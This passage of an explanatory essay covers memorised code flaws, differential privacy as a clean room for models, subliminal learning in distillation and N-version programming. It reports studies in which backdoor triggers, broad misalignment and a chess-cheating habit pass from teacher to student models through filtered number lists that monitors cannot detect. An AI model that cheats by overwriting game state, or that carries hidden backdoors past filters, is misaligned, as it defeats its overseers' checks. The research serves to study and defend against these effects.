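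Their execution test would find more of the recalled functions, but it was not designed to find flaws. A vulnerability often appears only on a rare input, such as a file that misstates the length of its contents. On ten ordinary inputs, the flawed function and a repaired version may behave identically, so the test could show that the model had recalled the function but not whether it had reproduced the flaw.

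Flaws that are common in the training data are probably more likely to return than rare ones. In the largest model's Python results, functionally recalled functions had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning within the training data, compared with 14 for functions that showed no sign of recall. An insecure login routine that hundreds of projects have adapted from the same tutorial is therefore probably more likely to return than a mistake in one obscure program.

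Even a low rate of recall can matter in a large program. Suppose a model has seen the originals of 500 functions, recalls 1 per cent of them, and one in 50 of the originals is insecure. It will reproduce five functions on average, and about one program in ten will contain a reproduced function that is insecure. The 1 per cent is within the range that Meeus and colleagues measured, but the other numbers are illustrative.

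Security is easier than copyright in one respect, because the owner of a vulnerable program can fix a flaw without proving where it came from. Evidence that the model recalled existing code can still help find flaws. If a new program overlaps heavily with a public project, its developer can look up that project's security advisories and try each reported attack on the new code. For chardet 7.0, the natural place to start would be the old version's bug reports, whatever similarity JPlag measures. Finding unreported flaws takes the same review and testing as for any other new code.

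## A mathematical definition of a clean room for generative models

The chardet dispute had no control like the one Gary Davidian provided for NEC. The equivalent would have been a copy of Claude that had never seen chardet. Computer scientists have based a definition on this kind of comparison. It measures how much more likely a model is to produce a protected work than the same model trained without that work.

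### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed the first such definition, near access-freeness. For every protected work C, they imagine a safe model whose developer trained it without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every protected work C and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y | x).

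The same limit applies to any set of outputs, such as everything a court would find substantially similar to C. Suppose the safe model would write something close to a certain poem by accident once in a trillion tries. If k is 10, the real model can do so at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as often, or about once in a billion tries.

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would cost far too much, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two and train one model on each half. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for that work. To generate text, they give each possible output the smaller of the two models' probabilities for it, then scale the results to add up to 1.

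In their example, one model recites poem A half the time, the other recites poem B half the time, and the two otherwise behave identically. Each poem has zero probability under one of the models, so the combined model never recites either. Every other output becomes twice as likely as before, which makes k equal to 1.

### Two ways to copy anyway

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2026) proves that a near access-free model can still reproduce its training data word for word. The first proof uses a training program that builds a hidden lookup table, with each work filed under a description of its ideas. Anyone may use ideas, so a user could innocently ask for rhyming advice about getting on in life and receive the full text of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*.

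Taking the smaller probability does not prevent this. Suppose only the first half of the data contains the book. Given that description, the first model returns the book with certainty, so it gives every other text a probability of zero. The second model gives the book a tiny probability, say 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The smaller probability is therefore zero for every text except the book, so scaling raises the book's probability to 1. This does not contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because their method sets a separate k for each prompt, and for this prompt k is 1,000, which is far too large to limit anything.

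The second proof keeps k small for every prompt. Its safe model prints random bits, so it cannot have copied anything. Suppose k is 8. When a user types a position in the training data, the real model prints the eight bits stored there. The safe model would print the same eight bits with probability 1/256, or 2⁻⁸, so the real model stays within the limit. Eight bits encode one character, so a user can collect a 1,000-character poem with 1,000 prompts.

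A smaller k only makes this slower. At k = 0.1, the model can print the correct value of a bit 53.6 per cent of the time. A user who asks for the same bit 5,000 times and takes the majority answer will almost always get it right.

Developers have no good reason to build models like these, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still help in practice. But a test on real models in *The Access–Similarity Lens* was discouraging. Saha, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion, then tried to reconstruct the fine-tuning examples. A near access-free method that rejects suspicious outputs hardly reduced their success, even when they made the method stricter.

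### Blameless users and clean training

Near access-freeness limits each answer separately, but people combine many answers and choose their prompts deliberately. Cohen therefore looks at the finished work that a user produces after any amount of prompting. The user may also have outside knowledge, written aux. Let τ(E; aux) be the probability that the user's finished work belongs to a set E. Let τ₋c(E; aux) be the same probability when the developer has scrubbed the training data of the protected work c and everything derived from it.

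SubSim(c) is the set of works substantially similar to c, and C₋D is the set of protected works to which the training data D gives no access. A user is β-blameless if, for every protected work c and any outside knowledge,

τ₋c(SubSim(C₋D ∪ {c}); aux) ≤ β.

In words, when she uses a model that has never seen c, she has at most a β chance of producing something like c, or like any other protected work missing from the data. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user satisfies

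τ(SubSim(C); aux) ≤ κ,

where C is the set of all protected works. A user who would almost never copy with the scrubbed models will then almost never copy with the real one. Someone who pastes a poem into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it gets no protection, because the scrubbed model would repeat it too.

This clean room isolates the model but not the user. George Harrison could have used a model that had never encountered "He's So Fine" and still steered it towards the tune he had forgotten, without knowing that his β was high. Cohen admits that nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless, and offers little more than a hunch that careful people can be: "I can't shake the belief that I could do it." Saha and colleagues add that copyright owners have no test that could expose a provider who falsely claims to meet the definition.

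### Differential privacy

Cohen uses differential privacy to show that a training method is clean. Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the result of a computation. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have ever shoplifted. Each person secretly tosses two coins, lies if both land heads, and otherwise tells the truth. A shoplifter is then three times as likely to say yes as anyone else, so a single yes is weak evidence. The researcher can still estimate the overall share of shoplifters because she knows how often people lie. If 35 per cent say yes, about 20 per cent have shoplifted.

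In general, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In the survey, e^ε is 3 (so ε is about 1.1) and δ is zero. A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for results that exceed the e^ε limit.

For a language model, a record is a piece of training text and the result is the whole trained model. During training, each piece of text contributes a change to the model's parameters. Developers limit the size of each change, add up the changes from a large batch, and add enough random noise to hide any single one.

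The guarantee also covers anything people later do with the model, including sending it millions of prompts. This rules out the bit-by-bit attack on a poem that appears once in the data, because a model trained without the poem would give the same answers almost as often, within the limits set by ε and δ.

### From privacy to a clean room

Cohen's theorem requires what the paper calls a golden dataset, in which at most one item is, or derives from, any given protected work. Such a dataset could include the cover of *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. If a golden dataset gives access to N protected works and the training is (ε, δ)-differentially private, the training is (κ, β)-clean for any

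κ ≥ (e^ε · N + 1)β + Nδ.

The proof starts with one protected work in the dataset. Scrubbing it removes only one record, so differential privacy limits the user's chance of copying that work to e^ε times her chance in the clean room, plus δ. Her chance in the clean room is at most β because she is blameless. Summing over all N works gives N(e^ε · β + δ). The remaining β in the bound covers protected works to which the dataset gives no access.

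Suppose a company trains on 20,000 protected works with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and a user's β is one in a billion. Then

κ = (7.39 × 20,000 + 1) × 10⁻⁹ + 20,000 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00015,

so she has at most about one chance in 6,700 of copying any protected work. With ε = 5, the limit rises to about one in 340.

Cohen's example, with 200,000 works and ε = 5, compares someone writing a wedding toast, who accepts a 10 per cent risk of copying, with Stephen King, who accepts one in a billion. Cohen says they need a β of about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, but his formula gives about 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The difference matters because he guesses that a conscientious user could achieve 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. Only 10⁻⁹ would be low enough for the toast, and neither would be low enough for King. The true risk is probably much lower than the bound, which adds up the risks from all 200,000 works, even those unrelated to weddings.

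Cohen thinks that building a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that building one large enough to pre-train a major model is hopeless. That leaves fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. But private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. Privately fine-tuning Claude before the chardet rewrite would not have removed what it had already learned about chardet.

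### From copied works to faults

None of these papers extends the theorem to software faults, so the following analysis is original rather than established. Adapting the theorem means replacing "substantially similar to c" with "contains fault f" and scrubbing every training file that contains f. If only one file contains it, differential privacy limits the real model's chance of writing the fault to e^ε times the scrubbed model's chance, plus δ. The algebra still works, but the theorem's assumptions fit faults badly.

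The first difficulty is that the scrubbed model may not be safe. It is very unlikely to write a particular long poem by accident, but it could easily omit a limit on password attempts, as programmers do. If it omits the limit in 2 per cent of login routines, the real model with ε = 2 could omit it in up to 15 per cent. The 2 per cent would be excused under copyright law as independent creation, but attackers can exploit those routines just as easily.

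*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) calculates how hard a secret must be to guess before differential privacy can protect it. To keep an attacker's chance of naming a randomly chosen secret in one guess below t, when δ is zero, the secret needs at least ε log₂ e + log₂(1/t) bits. For ε = 2 and a one-in-a-million chance, that is about 23 bits. A 64-bit number that opens a backdoor is well above this threshold. But the choice between writing "less than" and "at most" is only one bit, so differential privacy offers almost no protection against a programmer's mistake in that choice.

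A developer could use a trusted model as the reference instead of a scrubbed one. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) does this for copyright by pairing a strong model with a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. It blends the two models' predictions for each word, limiting how far the output can stray from the small model's. This closed up to 75 per cent of the gap in copying between the two models, and for one pair it added only about a tenth to the computing resources needed to generate text. For code, the small model could learn from carefully reviewed programs. But small models usually write worse code, so staying close to one could introduce more ordinary faults than it prevents.

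Repetition is a second difficulty, because a common fault may appear in hundreds of training files. When g files contain the fault, the factor e^ε becomes e^(gε). With ε = 2, the factor is about 55 for two files, 22,000 for five and 485 million for ten. If the scrubbed model would write the fault once in a billion tries, ten files raise the limit to 49 per cent. Eleven files raise it above 100 per cent, so it rules nothing out. Under the formula from Che and colleagues, even the 64-bit backdoor number loses its one-in-a-million protection once it appears in 16 files.

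Scrubbing is also harder for faults. Investigators can often trace copies of a novel to the original, but programmers make the same mistakes independently. And a developer who could find every file with a certain fault could repair or delete those files. Developers train on protected novels because models learn useful things from them, but they have no such reason to keep a known fault.

Private training is therefore most useful against rare, undiscovered faults, such as a backdoor that an attacker has planted in a few files. *Amulet* (2025), which describes a software library for testing how defences and attacks interact, reports an attack that used 67 planted records. It succeeded 98.9 per cent of the time against ordinary training and 2.0 per cent of the time against private training with ε = 1. The theoretical limit for 67 records is too loose to be useful, so private training worked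 much better than the theory guarantees. With 3,367 planted records, private training made no difference.

A bound that is small enough for copyright may be too large for safety. A publisher might accept a 0.00015 chance of copying, since it can pay the owner if that happens. But if the same bound applied to faults, a company that used a model to write 10,000 safety-critical routines a year could expect up to 1.5 faulty ones, and each could end up in every insulin pump that runs the software.

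For the bound to be one in a billion with the same ε and N, the clean-room rate would have to be below 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, even if δ were zero. Even showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a fault. The company would also need to know N, which is now the number of different faults in the training data, and nobody has a list of those.

### The cost of private training

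*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained privately from scratch, with ε = 2. The researchers used 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, and they used large batches of about 518,000 text sequences to reduce the effect of the noise. They found no memorised text, but the model answered only 11 per cent of the questions in a trivia test, compared with 40 per cent for a similar model trained without privacy. Overall, they judged it about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier.

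The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time, and some documents appeared in the training data up to seven times. For a short document repeated seven times, the factor rises from about 7 to e¹⁴, or 1.2 million, which is a weak guarantee for anyone who wants to prove that the model did not copy a particular document.

Private training also makes models less accurate. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles about scientific topics and checked each claim. VaultGemma got 39.5 per cent of its claims right, compared with 50.4 per cent for a similar non-private model. GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019 and predates all the source articles, got 39.1 per cent.

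Fine-tuning privately reduces output quality less. When Saha and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on short stories with ε = 5, its fluency score fell only from 3.86 to 3.58, and their attempts to reconstruct the training text succeeded much less often. But fluent text can still be wrong. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned another model on articles about recent AI systems, 37.7 per cent of its claims were right without privacy but only 31.6 per cent with ε = 8, compared with 32.9 per cent before any fine-tuning.

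They also taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those it saw 900 times in total. This was a small model with very little data, so the noise did more damage than it would in a large training run. Still, the experiment points to a serious problem for medical or engineering software. Noise that keeps a model from learning a planted backdoor can also keep it from learning a rare but correct warning about a drug interaction. The model can still learn a mistake that hundreds of programmers have made, because the mistake appears often enough in the data.

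## Subliminal learning: traits that pass through filtered data

Private training limits the influence of any one training example, so it offers little protection when an untrusted model has written all of them. Developers often use such data in distillation, where a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", usually to get similar abilities from a smaller or cheaper model. A developer who distrusts the teacher can ask it to write only about harmless subjects, then delete anything suspicious before training the student. The teacher is then on the exposed side of a clean room, the filter is the monitor, and the student is on the clean side.

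In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that traits can pass through this clean room. A student model can pick up a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published their paper in 2026.

### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. The student was a copy of the model without the instruction about owls. After training on the remaining lists, it chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). A control student learned from lists the model had written without the instruction.

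The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems, and it extended to harmful traits. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned one teacher to be broadly misaligned, and students trained on its number lists became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the work on three smaller open models because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for the GPT-4.1 models used in the main experiments. Each student trained on 10,000 filtered lists. One student based on Qwen gave Donald Trump's name in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral.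 Some Qwen students became less likely to name the elephant, dog or tiger after training on lists from a teacher that favoured that animal.

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell lists written by a teacher with a preference for pandas from control lists. Given one of each, it would pick the panda list only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If that small edge is real, the classifier would be right in about 5,300 of 10,000 pairs, while guessing would rarely be right in more than 5,100. A developer could then tell that the two collections differed, but not which lists to delete or what the trait was. She would also need control lists from a version of the teacher without the trait, which she is unlikely to have if she doesn't know what the trait is.

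### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

A teacher that continues a random list can write almost anything, which leaves plenty of room for a hidden trace. Gisler and colleagues used paraphrasing, which leaves much less. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. Another model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that scored 0.95 or less or contained words related to the animal, then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest.

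The control student learned from paraphrases by a teacher with no favourite animal. Students of the animal-loving teachers chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the control did, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The increase was less than 3 points for elephants and wolves, and it was not statistically significant for owls.

The trait passed even through text that contradicted it. The dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures", and its student still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often than the control did. For eagles, the difference was 12.8 points. The researchers found that the teachers had softened an insult in only 0.3 per cent of the accepted dolphin paraphrases they checked and 0.1 per cent of the eagle ones.

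This result leaves open whether a hidden trait can overcome strong training in the other direction. The control student also trained on thousands of insults to dolphins, and it chose dolphins about as often as before. Paraphrasing apparently has little effect on a model's preferences, so text that opposed the trait more strongly might still block it.

### Backdoors and cheating

A backdoor in an insulin pump could kill someone, while a preference for dolphins would do little harm. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The teachers then wrote 90,000 number lists, with no names and no French. Student models trained on these lists partly learned both the behaviour and its trigger, answering in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and for none of the others.

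These students learned from both the numbers and the probabilities that the teacher gave to its most likely next tokens at each step. Developers can use these probabilities in distillation if they have access to the teacher. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the numbers, they needed 4.5 million lists. The rate of French answers peaked at 17 per cent, then fell to 8.5 per cent by the end of training.

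In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its number lists, again with the probabilities, cheated or tried to in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model and at most 7.3 per cent for control students. The setups were somewhat artificial, and Dubiński and colleagues present the results as proof that such transfer can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

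### Why a shared starting point matters

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers used to compute all its outputs, so a change that makes a model favour owls can also slightly change how it continues a list of numbers.

A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how a student can pick up a teacher's liking for owls by training only on the teacher's answer to a number question. The model's answer is a + b, and its liking for owls is b. The teacher and student both start with a and b at 0. Raising the teacher's b to 1 gives it a liking for owls and also changes its answer to 1. The student then trains only to give the answer 1. Both parameters affect that answer equally, so training raises each to 0.5. The student now gives the same answer as the teacher and has half its liking for owls.

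If the student is a different model, whose number answer is a − b, the same training moves it to a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. It also gives the right number, but its preference for owls is weaker than before.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of the first case for a single small training step. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, sketch the argument. Let Δ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix J describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in each parameter. Teacher and student started with the same parameters, so their outputs now differ by about JΔ. One training step that reduces this difference moves the student's parameters by

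δ = η JᵀJΔ,

where η is a small positive step size. The student's movement in the teacher's direction is then

Δ · δ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so to a first approximation the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through one small training step that reduced some loss L, such as its error when asked to name the owl. Then Δ = −ε∇L for some small positive ε, and the student's step changes L by about −(η/ε)|JΔ|². The student therefore gets better at naming the owl too, unless the teacher's outputs on the training prompts did not change. If the student had started from different parameters, the difference in outputs would no longer be JΔ, so the formula would no longer contain a square and the student could move toward the teacher or away from it.

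The theorem covers one training step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the whole process in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student learned only to copy three spare outputs of the teacher on images of random noise, without ever seeing a digit or a label. It still identified 55 per cent of digits correctly, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

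On 78 per cent of training steps, the update pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The average cosine was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When the researchers removed that component from each update, the student copied the spare outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent. This is strong evidence that the mechanism in the theorem causes the transfer, at least in small networks. But removing the component requires knowing the trait in advance. A milder method, which kept the student close to its original behaviour early in training, reduced accuracy only to 49 per cent.

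The theorem also does not specify how large the effect will be. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained students to copy only its outputs on handwritten digits. Students with a small, fully connected network made the mistake about 41 per cent as often as the teacher, but those with convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch, almost never made it.

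Experiments with language models mostly support the view that the teacher and student must share a starting point. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They also trained a Qwen teacher to count letters. A Qwen student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent accuracy at counting letters. A student based on Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control. Direct training raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9 per cent, so it was able to learn the skill.

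### Competing explanations

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a more specific account for language models. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that training on the teacher's number lists gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, almost none of the trait passed to the student.

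The account also predicts which traits will pass. In one model, steering vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs failed to make the model favour those animals, and none of the four preferences passed to students. The account explains skills less well. Dubiński and colleagues had a student learn subliminally to predict the outputs of a small random network. The best single steering vector they could find matched the student on familiar kinds of input, but did much worse on inputs between the values used in training.

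In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect to the training method. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called its rank. They found that traits passed best at middling ranks and not at all when they trained every parameter. If they were right, developers could avoid the problem by spending the extra compute on full fine-tuning.

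*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that this would not be safe. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, or step size, at every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, the smallest add-ons transferred the trait best. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 lists, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference for cats. A developer who trained a model on a small sample of the data and found no transfer could still get it from the full dataset.

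Another finding by Nief and colleagues holds up better. The trait often appears only when the wording around a question matches the wording used in training. One Qwen student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction named the wolf 50 per cent of the time when that instruction was present, 13 per cent with no instruction, and 20 per cent with an instruction that called the model ChatGPT. The original model named it about 9 per cent of the time. Changing the opening instruction is an easy way to weaken the effect, but testers could miss a trait if their wording differs from that of the eventual users.

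### Finding the trait afterwards

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour, whatever the example appears to be about, so it could in principle find harmful examples that nobody can recognise by reading. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions on three models, with three animal preferences for each. The best version worked well in some cases. For one Qwen model and a preference for dogs, the top-ranked tenth of tokens had the same effect as the whole dataset. The ranking was much less reliable for elephants, and in the largest model, ranking whole examples failed for every animal except the dog.

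Weckbecker and colleagues got better results by looking for tokens where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. Their method requires several teachers that differ only in the trait, and attribution requires examples of the unwanted behaviour, so both suit a developer who already knows what to look for. Attribution also takes a lot of compute on large datasets because it calculates the effect of every example on the model's parameters.

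Testing the student only for the teacher's known trait can also miss other traits that were passed on. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) compared 30 possible answers for each teacher. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained proportionally more than the teacher's preferred one. For instance, a teacher told to prefer emerald increased its student's preference for green more than for emerald.

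*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called STIFLE that works even if the developer doesn't know what the trait is. The suspect teacher writes datasets for several different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the student on each. The trait should change every copy in much the same way, while the skills learned should vary by task. STIFLE therefore searches for a direction in the parameters where the average change is large compared with its variance. Suppose four copies move by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 8, 5 and 9 along a skill's direction. The skill has the larger average, 6 against 1, but the average divided by the variance is 200 for the trait and 0.8 for the skill.

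In tests with ten tasks, removing the direction that STIFLE found suppressed the animal preference with almost no loss of task performance. Exaggerating the direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so the researchers could identify the trait. The tests covered only animal preferences in one Qwen model with one LoRA setting, and Egan and colleagues leave backdoors to future work. The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so someone has to interpret the result. To use ten tasks, a developer also has to prepare ten datasets and fine-tune ten copies of the model.

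*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a "weight lens" that requires only one trained model and identified the trait of nearly every student tested. These methods look promising for simple preferences, but they do not yet justify trusting a student whose teacher may have carried a backdoor.

### Closing the channel

Content filters are still worth using. In a related effect called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary questions. Even after a filter removes every mention of the United Kingdom, the preference can pass through the answers to a different model. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often spot faint traces of the preference in those answers, so a better filter might catch them. But a filter that reads for meaning would find no such traces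 in a list of random numbers.

Using a student from a different model family addresses this problem more directly, because that student is much less likely to pick up a trace that depends on the teacher's own parameters. This safeguard has the best theoretical and experimental support of those available, but it is incomplete. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. It also doesn't protect against content that any model can learn, such as a wrong insulin formula written out in the training data.

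Models from "different families" must have different starting parameters; a different product name is not enough. Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors from each of two OLMo versions helped to predict the other version's number lists, which suggests that traits could pass between related versions of a model.

Keeping the teacher and student in separate model families is harder for some developers than for others. A company that builds its own models often wants to use its best one to train the next, and a student usually learns better when it starts from the teacher's parameters. To keep the families separate, the company would have to give up that advantage and either train a second base model or use a competitor's model as the teacher.

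It could instead have a model from another family reword the suspect teacher's data, much as a clean team rewrites a program. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers in each answer or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal in earlier experiments. The signal survived paraphrasing in Gisler and colleagues' work because the suspect teacher did the paraphrasing. Rewording means running a second model over every example, and that model can add its own mistakes.

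Both approaches require the developer to know where the data came from. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model produced each example and testing that model directly for unwanted traits, but did not try this. The records would take up little space, since a 100-byte label on each of a billion examples comes to 100 gigabytes. A developer could use them to exclude data from related models or, as with AI-written code, to trace bad data later, though the records would not stop a trait from passing on their own.

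Accurate labels are harder to get. A data supplier may sell output from its own-brand assistant without saying that it built the assistant on the same open model as the customer's student. The label therefore has to name the base model as well as the product. Web text usually has no such label, so a developer can only guess how much of it came from models related to its own.

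## The Knight–Leveson experiment: isolated teams that made the same mistakes

A developer who trains a student model on data from another model family assumes the two models do not share hidden traits. In the 1970s software engineers began to rely on a similar assumption, that programmers who work apart will not make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system acts on the majority's answer. Two versions cannot produce a majority, but a disagreement can still trigger a safe response. Swedish State Railways, for example, controlled signals around Gothenburg with two programs and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed.

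N-version programming separates teams much as a clean room does, but the separation has to do more than show that nobody copied. The versions' failures must be statistically independent, which means that one version's failure on an input makes another's no more likely.

### What a small correlation does

Suppose two versions of an insulin pump controller each fail once in 10,000 runs. If they fail independently, they fail together once in 100 million runs. If each fails with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, then

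P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With ρ = 0.1, the two versions fail together about once in 100,000 runs, a thousand times as often as if their failures were independent. When one version fails, the other fails too about one time in ten. For pumps that deliver 146 million doses a year, this correlation raises the number of double failures per year from one or two to about 1,460.

This can happen without any contact between the teams. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 1 per cent of those and on no others. Each version still fails once in 10,000 runs overall, but the two fail together once in a million, because both fail only on the hard inputs. When separately made components fail on the same input, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

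### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Their 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The program checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Knight and Leveson had corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment exposed. They told the students not to discuss the work and answered their questions by email.

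Every version had to pass 200 random tests. Each version got a different set, so that the screening would not remove the same common faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on a million random inputs. They counted a failure if a version crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from a thoroughly tested reference program's.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the inputs. Given their individual failure rates, independence predicts about 126 inputs on which two or more versions fail. The actual number was 1,255. Knight and Leveson measured the gap as

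z = (K − nP) ÷ √(nP(1 − P)),

where K is the observed number of shared failures, n is the number of tests and P is the probability of a shared failure under independence. A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level, and they got 100.51.

Physical distance between the teams did not prevent shared failures. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine version failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two versions would probably never have failed on the same input.

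Some shared mistakes were about geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for this or the other common faults. The students couldn't copy from each other, but they had learned much the same mathematics and had to solve the same awkward cases.

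### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment was a small classroom exercise with casual programming and weak testing. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their versions failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. One of their programmers had more than ten years of professional experience, and his faults still coincided with those of a student with none. A NASA study of 20 versions, conducted by a team that included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

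The critics were right that the program was small, at no more than about 1,000 lines, but the critics' own program was not much larger. Knight and Leveson had also said from the start that their result might not extend to other programs.

Another objection was that a vote goes wrong only if the failing versions give the same wrong answer. If their answers differ, the system can at least detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer has also failed. That depends on the system, since a train can stop and wait but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. The objection did not change their findings, because they got the same numbers when they repeated the vote on each result separately.

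A single version failed about 700 times per million inputs on average, and a three-version vote reduced that to about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once per million inputs, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated its failure rate roughly forty-fold.

The dispute mattered because aviation regulators want critical systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level of reliability. Showing directly that a system meets the target would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years, and testing for that long would make the assumption unnecessary.

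### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Writing several versions of a program used to take a lot of work, but AI models have made it easy. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original missile specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a 200-test screen and were then run on a million inputs. More than half of the 48 never failed, but two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

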